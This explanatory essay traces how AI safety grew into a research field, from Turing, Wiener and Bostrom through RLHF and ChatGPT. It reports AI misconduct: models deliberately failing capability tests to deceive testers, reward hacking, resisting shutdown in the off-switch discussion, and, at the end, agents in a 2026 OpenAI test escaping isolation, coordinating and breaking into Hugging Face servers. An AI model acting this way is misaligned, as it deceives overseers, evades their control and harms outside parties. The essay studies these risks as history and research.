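# AI safety as a young research field: how it grew and why it draws people early in their careers

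## What is AI safety, and when does a topic become a research field?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In about 25 years the subject grew from a few people writing outside universities into a field with teams at the companies that build frontier AI, institutes in several governments and a visible share of the papers at the main machine-learning conferences. Many people who enter the field are at the start of their careers.

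Technical AI safety researchers work on AI systems themselves, while governance researchers work on the laws, standards and institutions around them. AI ethics is closely related and studies the harm that AI does to people and groups now, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. Researchers disagree about whether it is a separate field.

### What the researchers do

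Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, shows how this differs from making a system capable. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it did not follow instructions. To get the French for "apple", a user could type a short list of English words, each followed by its French translation (such as "strawberry" and then "fraise"), and end the list with "apple". GPT-3 would probably continue with "pomme". The essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* uses this example to argue that GPT-3 could already do such tasks, and that alignment techniques turned it into a product anyone could use.

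The best known of those techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, attribute the method's usefulness to the fact that, on complex language tasks, judging an answer is easier than writing one. The method works less well once people can no longer judge the answers, so some alignment researchers look for ways to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. In one proposal, called debate, an AI system defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself, and a person decides which side won. Researchers test such schemes on tasks where the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert, who then judges how well the supervisor did.

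Interpretability is the attempt to understand what happens inside a trained model. If an image classifier labels a photograph "wolf", older tools can highlight the parts of the picture that most influenced the label, which may turn out to be the snow in the background. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a newer branch, seek a fuller causal account. They record the model's intermediate computations and try to work out what each step represents, hoping to predict and steer the model's behaviour.

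Researchers who evaluate dangerous capabilities study what harm a model could help someone do. They might test whether a chatbot will give usable instructions for synthesising a dangerous chemical. For some risks they run a standard set of questions on many models, and for others they use red-teaming, in which a tester plays a malicious user. The tester first has to decide what the attacker wants, knows and can do, because safeguards that stop a novice may not stop a chemist.

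A governance researcher might draft a licensing scheme that requires a company to get a permit before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. She then has to decide what the limit should be and how a regulator would find out that a company had exceeded it. Other researchers study the frameworks in which frontier companies promise extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. According to *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), these frameworks differ in name and structure but focus on the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and loss of human control over AI.

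### All harm, or only catastrophe?

A licensing law and a study of a model's inner computations share no method. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider whether a common purpose connects them. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems.

Many researchers would agree with this if asked. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that shaped the early technical agenda, defines its subject as unintended and harmful behaviour in badly designed systems, without mentioning catastrophe. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field often works with a narrower concept. They borrow a distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative concept, which determines what they actually count. As evidence of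 the operative concept, they cite the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work. Its founders said their main reason for creating it was the possibility that misaligned AI is the greatest risk civilisation has faced. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also cite an introduction by Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, which starts from the worry that people will build agents far more intelligent than humans, with goals that conflict with human goals.

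The two philosophers call this narrower idea the Catastrophic Conception. It defines AI safety as work on catastrophic harm from future systems, including existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Their evidence is mostly mission statements, introductions and definitions in papers, which shows that prominent people and organisations talk this way but not how many working researchers do. They discuss another rival, the Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates their likelihood and manages the risk. That would leave out licensing proposals and theoretical work on whether intelligent agents in general have reason to seek power.

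Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety the field should use. They say a good concept should explain why the field's central projects belong together, and using it should help reduce harm. Their case is strong on the first criterion. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on present models, and little in its methods ties it to extinction. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training text contains, so a definition that includes research on one but not the other divides a single phenomenon.

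They discuss harm reduction by comparing imaginary research communities. One ranks projects, and picks experts to advise governments, purely by how much harm each is expected to prevent. The others do the same but consider only future catastrophes, or only work that uses engineering methods. They argue that each restriction excludes some project or expert that would have done more good. Considering only catastrophes also favours insiders. If two teams ran similar experiments on a present-day model, only the team that framed its results in terms of future systems would count as doing safety research, and people who write that way tend to already accept the narrow view.

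One worry is that the wide definition would put work on catastrophe at a disadvantage. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it does not.

This half of the argument is weaker than it looks because it almost assumes that the wide community does better. That community's imagined members rank every project by expected harm prevented, but real funders have no agreed scale for comparing a fairer hiring process with a small drop in the probability of extinction. A community with a narrow focus might well do more about catastrophe than one that has to make that comparison for every grant.

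The definitions classify work on a hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men differently. An engineer who works to remove the gap is doing AI safety on the Safety Conception. Her colleague, who builds a procedure for rejected applicants to learn the reasons and contest them, may not be, because he seeks justice for people the tool has already harmed, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini count that as a different goal. The same reasoning excludes much work on power and legitimacy, so their definition is narrower than it sounds. On the Catastrophic Conception, neither is doing AI safety. Current practice is close to this view. Silva and Oduro class research on discrimination as ethics, and they report that most frontier companies' frameworks contain no threshold for it. A model that systematically disadvantaged Black applicants would trigger no safeguard except under the frameworks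 of NVIDIA and Cohere, which cover discrimination.

A model might deceive its testers, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous capabilities. Work on detecting this counts as AI safety under the Safety Conception, because the model may do harm once people rely on the test result. It also counts under the Catastrophic Conception, where a central fear is an AI system that hides its aims until nobody can interfere. It fits the Engineering Conception less easily, because traditional safety engineering never dealt with a machine that works against its inspectors. Nearly everyone would therefore include this work in AI safety, and the disagreement is about which other topics to include.

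The two cases are also similar because a tester who sees only outputs can miss both problems. The model may behave well only while someone is watching, and the hiring tool may produce balanced totals through a discriminatory process. Finding either problem requires examining how the system works internally, which is the kind of continuity Harding and Kirk-Giannini have in mind.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point to conflicts instead. Researchers worried about misinformation want models that invent fewer facts. Researchers worried about an AI takeover may object, because the same improvement makes a model more competent and therefore harder to catch if it has hidden aims. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want both groups to publish in the same venues, but Jha and colleagues want separate submission tracks and reviewer pools. Conflict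 alone does not split a field. Medicine, for example, remains one field even though doctors disagree about side effects. Jha and colleagues also do not measure how often the conflict arises, and they leave for future work the question of how far reducing invented facts also strengthens the abilities that a scheming model would need.

### How "safety" and "alignment" changed their meaning

AI safety is hard to define partly because researchers have changed how they use the word "safety". In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from safety science, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that people who write about AI have stretched the word to cover new kinds of harm, from biased hiring systems to loss of control over a superintelligent machine, as well as milder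 harm, such as a chatbot that leaves its user anxious or dependent. They attribute much of this change to the technology, since older machines could do few of these things.

*"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, written by a founding research director at the British government's AI safety institute, gives the opposite account. In this version, a community that cared about existential risk from the outset adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015 to look more respectable. The phrase was broad enough to include keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and some members later began to say "AI existential safety" because the broad term had diluted their concern. Since then "AI safety" has drifted back towards its narrow sense, and political hostility to the word "safety" has led some to say "AI security" instead. A researcher recently told the author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety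 stuff". The author remarks that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

These accounts differ because they follow different groups of people. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) supports the engineering lineage. It reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data rather than machine takeover. This result partly reflects the search, which looked for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and so brought in a great deal of ordinary reliability research. The review also left out the online forums where people concerned with existential risk hold much of their discussion.

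"Security" also has a technical sense, apart from the rebranding. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves "safety" for avoiding unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system. Companies also use the word "safety". In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) warn human-computer interaction researchers against lending legitimacy to the corporate version.

The word "alignment" has moved further from its original meaning. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, it began as a name for the hard technical problem within existential safety, which was how to build an AI system that people could trust with real power because it would not act against them. Most AI researchers ignored the problem or thought it silly. After GPT-3, they needed a word for getting language models to do what people want, and they adopted "alignment". The essay objects to this use because a model can fail at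 a task simply because it lacks the ability, and such a failure is not evidence of what it is trying to do. It adds that a developer who calls a model "aligned" usually means that the model seems aligned, and has no proof.

Jha and colleagues group the current uses of "alignment" into three. A system may count as aligned if it reliably does the tasks that people give it, if it does not create or worsen bad trends in society, or if it is not steering the world towards outcomes that people would reject. The deceptive model could pass as aligned in the first sense for as long as its deception worked, even though it was misaligned in the third sense all along. Research on language processing uses the word even more broadly. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) finds that safety is the most common target of alignment work there, but that the papers also cover personalisation,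 transfer between languages and humour. Anyone who counts "alignment papers" to measure the field of AI safety will therefore include many people who have never thought of themselves as working on it.

### The marks of a field

If neither the name nor the definition settles who belongs to the field, one can look at how the people are organised. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "field" for any recognisably cohesive community of researchers studying a subject, and they accept that some readers will call it a discipline only if it has university departments. They think boundaries matter because these affect what researchers read, whom they work with, how they judge each other's work and whom governments consult as experts. The effects grow once conferences, journals and funding bodies fix the boundaries.

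A field needs shared problems that are specific enough for a newcomer to work on one and for others to tell whether she has made progress. AI safety has had such a list since *Concrete Problems*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts that the list contained five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

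A research field also needs venues where researchers publish and criticise results. AI ethics has had two main conferences of its own since 2018, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. They assembled their safety papers by adding work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an earlier collection. Much of that work first appears as preprints and blog posts.

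A research field also has paid jobs in which people can do the work for years, and training that prepares them for those jobs. In old disciplines, most of this training comes from university degrees, but in AI safety much of it comes from field-building, which is deliberate work to enlarge a research field through courses, fellowships, grants and career advice. Funders pay for the jobs and the training, so they influence which questions people can afford to study.

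The last part of a field is its gatekeepers: reviewers, hiring managers, grant-makers and the people who choose fellows. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how communities set their boundaries by deciding who does "real" safety research, which venues confer status and which problems deserve funding. A topic has become a field when these parts support one another, so that a person can learn the problems, publish on them, earn a living working on them and be rejected by gatekeepers whose judgement others in the field accept. AI safety has all of these parts in some form, but some are less developed than others. Because it has no conference of its own and no standard degree, the people who select fellows and award grants have more say over who becomes a safety researcher than their counterparts do in an established science.

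## Who worked on AI safety before there were capable systems to study?

In 2000, AI safety had no shared list of problems, no dedicated venue and hardly any paid jobs. A few mathematicians had warned about intelligent machines decades earlier. Those who took up the subject after 2000 were mostly writers and philosophers, who had to reason about machines that nobody could yet build. Machine-learning researchers began to join them only around 2015.

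### Three early warnings

The computing pioneer Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, said on a BBC radio discussion programme that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said people would then "have to expect the machines to take control", but offered no remedy. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), an article sceptical of later fears, quotes these lines and adds that Turing thought the prospect remote, though "not astronomically remote". He expected such machines within the next millennium, if they came at all.

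Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a fuller argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He cited existing programs that learned to play checkers from the record of past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. He concluded that people were wrong to think a machine could produce only what its makers had put into it.

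Wiener then argued that a machine's makers may in principle be able to understand what it is doing, but their criticism will come too late if understanding it takes them longer than the machine takes to act. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch an attack. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, so its designers would use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules and sacrifice the nation's survival.

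The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway improvement. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

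Good was recommending that people build an ultraintelligent machine. As Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* points out, people who quote the passage often drop the proviso, and they also drop the paper's opening sentence, where Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Yet in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already named the extermination of the human race as a possible outcome. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

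None of the three men turned his warning into a research programme. The writer Vernor Vinge revived Good's idea in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil turned it into a cheerful forecast for 2045. Burden and colleagues (2023) recount in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that the astronomer Martin Rees placed both of them on "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. Wiener's argument seems to have had less of a following. A contributor to the forum LessWrong who wrote about it in 2013, in *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, was struck by how closely it matched ideas the forum had been discussing for years.

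### An institute, a philosopher and a forum

The first organisation devoted to AI safety was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The institute planned to build an AI itself. According to the wiki *Timeline of AI safety*, it told the tax authorities that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

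Yudkowsky expected the first AI system that could improve itself to become powerful so quickly that nobody could stop it, so he tried to specify in advance what it should choose to do. In one proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the system would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. Burden and colleagues note that he left open how much agreement this required. The institute later stopped trying to bring about advanced AI and worked on its dangers instead. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012 or 2013.

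Yudkowsky had no capable AI system to test, so he played the part of one confined to a computer and tried to talk another person, the gatekeeper, into letting it out. *Timeline of AI safety* lists three of these games between 2002 and 2005, and the gatekeeper gave in each time. Three conversations between people are poor evidence about machines, but they do count against the idea that a human guard is reliable.

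The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a university in 2005, when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Its staff studied threats to humanity's long-term prospects, including advanced AI. Other people met online through Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006. Yudkowsky's posts there led to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well that also became a main place to discuss the dangers of AI.

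The investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for much of this early work. Many of the people involved were transhumanists, who hope that technology will help people overcome their biological limits. In 2010, a student who wanted to work on AI safety could find a charity, an Oxford institute and a website, but no computer science department that taught it. From about 2013 the group grew closer to effective altruism, a young movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to that movement, made AI safety a focus area in 2016.

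### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom brought the ideas of this period together in *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the word to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Burden and colleagues set out the book's central argument and its sources. The argument has two premises.

One premise, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that capability and goals can vary independently. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he argues that this skill can serve any goal. A very intelligent system need not conclude that it should be kind, just as a brilliant chess player need not care about anything beyond the game.

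The other premise is that most goals give a system reasons to do the same few things. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a goal-seeking system would tend to preserve itself, since it cannot reach its goal if it no longer exists. It would also tend to acquire resources, improve itself and resist changes to its goal. Bostrom developed this argument into what he calls instrumental convergence.

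Together the premises imply that a superintelligent system with a carelessly chosen goal would compete with people for resources and resist being switched off. Bostrom had illustrated this in 2003 with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine isn't hostile towards people, but it turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it stops people from interfering because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

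Giving the machine a more modest goal, such as making one million paperclips and then shutting down, does not remove the danger, because the machine can never be completely certain that it has made exactly a million. If it is 99.9999 per cent sure, counting again would make it slightly surer. Since nothing else has value under its goal, even this tiny gain justifies any harm to people, and the machine has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

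Adding an off switch does not easily solve the problem either. Nate Soares and colleagues asked how much a system should value letting people press the switch. If it values this less than continuing its task, it has a reason to stop them, and if it values this more, it has a reason to make them press the switch. Designers might try to make the system value both equally, but then it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they do not pay off.

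Bostrom goes further than Wiener, whose bottle factory owner fails because he notices the mistake too late. Bostrom's machine has a reason to keep its owner from correcting the mistake at all.

The argument has gaps, however. The orthogonality thesis shows only that a highly capable system could have a terrible goal. How likely developers are to produce one depends on how they build and train it, and in 2014 nobody knew how anyone would build a superintelligence. The second premise applies best to a system that always picks the action that maximises the expected value of its goal. Burden and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, resembles this in some sense. They add that humans do not obviously behave this way, so human-level intelligence does not require it. Whether the same is true of more capable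 machines was an open question that no experiment of the time could settle.

### Why most machine-learning researchers stayed away

*Superintelligence* won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk and wide press coverage, but most people who built AI systems were unimpressed, and many thought the danger too distant to study. Neural networks had only begun to work well in 2012, and the most impressive systems of the next two years recognised objects in photographs and played Atari games. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. *Mocking AI Panic* objected that pundits had usually overstated the progress made since Turing's day. These doubts were reasonable given the evidence in 2014 and the field's long record of failed promises. But someone who expected a solution to take decades could agree that the danger was distant and still want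 to start work.

Others complained that the discussion was imprecise. Even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which called for more research on the subject, said that talk of superintelligence could lead to needless speculation. It cited two critics, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. It also noted that MIRI worked at a "more philosophical level" and had done little on modern machine learning. MIRI's researchers proved theorems about idealised agents. A doctoral student who trained neural networks could agree with Bostrom's book and still have no experiment to run.

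David Krueger, now a machine-learning researcher, was a student at the time. He is a committed advocate, and he wrote his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), more than a decade later. He recalls first taking AI seriously as an undergraduate in 2007, after meeting an admirer of Kurzweil, though he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. In late 2012 he watched an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Within an afternoon he had cut his estimate to a couple of decades, and he decided to join a research group that worked on neural networks. He believes he was the second person, after Owain Evans, to enter AI largely out of fear of human extinction.

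Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013. He expected the experts there either to have good reasons not to worry or to be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, but most of them turned out not to have thought about it. Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He also remembers Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, arguing that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent.

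The memoir dismisses such objections as poor. The whale example does count against the idea that making a network bigger is enough to make it intelligent, which was still being debated in 2014. But it does not answer Bostrom's argument, which does not depend on how people reach superintelligence. Bengio later changed his mind and became a prominent advocate of work on these risks.

### The Puerto Rico conference

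People who wanted machine-learning researchers to take AI safety seriously needed allies with scientific standing. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, was the best placed. In 2014 he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a joint warning about superintelligent machines. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark and others founded that year, held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where AI researchers met people who had been writing about the long-term danger.

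About 8,600 people signed an open letter that came out of the meeting. In mild terms, the signatories asked researchers to work out how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding the potential pitfalls". A longer document on research priorities accompanied the letter and covered many subjects besides accidents. It included, deep in the text, a version of Bostrom's second premise, that a system that selects the actions that best complete its task would rationally avoid being deactivated or given another purpose.

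The text was mild enough for people with very different fears to sign it, as Krueger noticed at the time. After Bengio sent his research group an article critical of the letter, Krueger replied that the priorities document lacked urgency, "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support". He wanted research to shift radically towards these problems, and he wanted political change even more. The exchange ran to 66 replies, 32 of them by Krueger and Bengio. Because the memoir reproduces Krueger's opening email, this episode is better documented than the conversation over drinks. The email is also more cautious than the memoir's title suggests. In it, Krueger conceded that nobody had proved an AI system would seek power by default, and he thought the study of such risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field".

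After the letter, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and the institute set up a grant programme for research on making AI safe and beneficial. One grant supported Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, who later wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five co-authors.

### Five problems for a laboratory

Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for people who trained models. They used "accident" to mean unintended harm from a badly designed system. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

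The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrates each kind with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | Where the design goes wrong | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | The objective leaves out things that matter | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest route |
| Avoiding reward hacking | The objective can be met by a trick | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess |
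| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | Throw away a lost phone because it cannot ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Learning requires trying things out | Put a wet mop into an electrical socket |
| Robustness to distributional shift | The training setting differs from the place of use | Clean a factory floor with habits that were safe only in an office |

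Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over because its objective gives the vase no value. The designer can subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot could also damage a wall or short out a socket, and nobody can list every mishap in advance.

A more general remedy is to penalise any change to the room. The designer subtracts from the robot's reward a penalty that grows with the difference between the room's current state and its starting state. The robot now avoids breaking the vase, but it also has a reason to stop everyone else from changing anything. If a colleague puts a cup on the table, the robot gets more reward by taking it away.

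The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Then the robot isn't penalized for the colleague's cup, because the cup would have been there anyway. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops moving while it carries a heavy box may drop it. The difference between the two versions of the room is also hard to measure, because a spinning fan counts as constant or as always changing depending on how the designer describes the room.

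Amodei and colleagues also consider penalising the robot's power to cause change, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Empowerment, a measure from information theory, captures how much an agent's possible actions could determine what happens next. But it measures how precisely the agent can control events, not how large the effects are. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of empowerment, because it can either press the button or not. A robot with this penalty might also smash the vase now to lose the option of breaking it later.

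Amodei and colleagues argue for studying side effects in general, rather than leaving each designer to write a better objective, because the same mishaps recur across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a system might learn what to leave alone in one job and apply that to another. This made side effects a question for machine-learning research.

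"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" drew partly on older ideas. It traces its side-effects problem to an informal discussion of "low impact agents" by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, and it lists that institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community". The paper takes up some of the futurists' questions but keeps its distance from their scenarios. As a result, resistance to being switched off, which was central to Bostrom's argument, is not among its five problems and is mentioned only in passing, as an interesting problem in its own right.

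The experiments they proposed were small. To study side effects, a researcher would build a simulated room with a block to move and vases in the way, rearrange the vases before every trial, and see whether an agent learned to avoid them without being told to. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) soon provided a similar test, in which an agent could reach its goal but lost points for pushing a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it.

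## How did more capable AI turn a niche concern into an academic and industry field?

In 2017, a safety researcher who wanted to run an experiment usually had to build a toy world for it, such as a grid in which an agent might push a box permanently into a corner. By late 2026, researchers had investigated a real break-in by AI agents, and companies and governments were paying people to prevent more. More capable AI contributed to this change by giving researchers systems to experiment on, making the danger easier to believe in, leading companies to create safety jobs and bringing in governments. Donors were also spending more on the subject in these years, so it is hard to say how much of the growth the technology caused.

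### Learning from comparisons

A researcher who wants a simulated robot to do a backflip could try to write a formula that rewards the right movements at the right moments, but the robot might well score highly without flipping. She would still recognise a backflip when she saw one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this ability to recognise good behaviour as the basis for the training method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They presented it as a step towards solving the problem of badly chosen objectives that Bostrom and *Concrete Problems* had described.

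The method trains two neural networks together. One controls the robot, and the other, the reward model, predicts how much a person would like what the robot does. Four steps run side by side:

1. The robot moves, at first more or less at random, and the computer records it.
2. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. She can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
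3. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit her choices so far.
4. The robot's network practises to get the highest score it can from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for the two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

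exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. With totals of 2 and 1, the formula gives the first clip a 73 per cent chance of being picked. Training then applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if she picks the first clip and 1.31 if she picks the second, in which case training changes the scores more. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random.

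An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, more than anyone could watch, so the reward model scores most of it in place of a person. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. The robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour. On eight standard robotics tasks, about 700 comparisons brought agents close to the level they reached when trained on the true score. Results on Atari games were less consistent, and the agent that learned Qbert from human feedback never got past the first level.

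When people compared clips only at the start of training, an agent playing the tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept the same rally going endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the agent maximised that part. The 2016 list had described this problem in an imaginary office, but researchers could now watch it happen in a running system and test a remedy, which was to keep asking for comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed.

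### How the method became part of a product

Training language models became a much larger use of the method. OpenAI's alignment team applied it to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. Contractors then ranked the model's answers, and the team used the rankings to train it further, much as Christiano and colleagues had used comparisons of clips to train the robot.

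The contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's, although GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger. When both models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It was no less biased on two standard tests, and it did worse than GPT-3 on some language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this drop in performance an "alignment tax". They could greatly reduce it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

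"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" claims only to have aligned its model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than with human values in general.

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods, adding conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. This brought a technique that safety researchers had developed on simulated robots into a mass-market product. The launch announcement lists flaws that came from the training. For example, the model was wordy because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

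This success helped the field by showing that alignment work could produce measurable results and a useful system, both of which an ordinary machine-learning researcher could respect. But it also made language models easier to sell, which gave companies a reason to build stronger ones.

Burden and colleagues say deep learning caused the wider shift from theory to experiment by giving researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like. MIRI, however, continued to look for mathematical foundations because it thought neural networks were already too poorly understood to be made safe by trial and error. Burden and colleagues think MIRI's approach has little chance of succeeding in time if today's methods lead fairly directly to superintelligence.

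### The worry becomes easier to believe

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within months well-known people were publicly voicing the concerns about AI that Krueger's labmates had found so strange a decade earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Musk among others, calling for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose online course had alarmed Krueger, left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He now thought machines could surpass people much sooner than he had expected.

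On 30 May, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories who worked in AI. The Puerto Rico letter of 2015 had attracted far more names, but it referred only to "pitfalls", not extinction.

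The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. That suspicion is reasonable for the executives, since calling their product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. It applies less to Hinton, who had just given up his job at one of these companies, or to Bengio, a university professor. The signatures record people's opinions and add no new evidence about how machines behave, but it matters to a student choosing a research topic whether the best-known people in her discipline take it seriously.

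Between 2023 and 2026, AI models became able to complete much longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person needs for the task, and most of the tasks involve software. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this figure at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, METR could establish only that the figure was at least 16 hours. METR calls measurements beyond that point unreliable because its tasks are too short. A later correction lowered its values for recent models by up to a fifth, which is small compared with the increase since GPT-4.

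### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several released and unreleased models could exploit software flaws. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an AI agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated virtual computers and intended them to work alone and offline. According to the company's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and to reach the internet. Some began to look for solutions on other companies' systems. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

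According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test found the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

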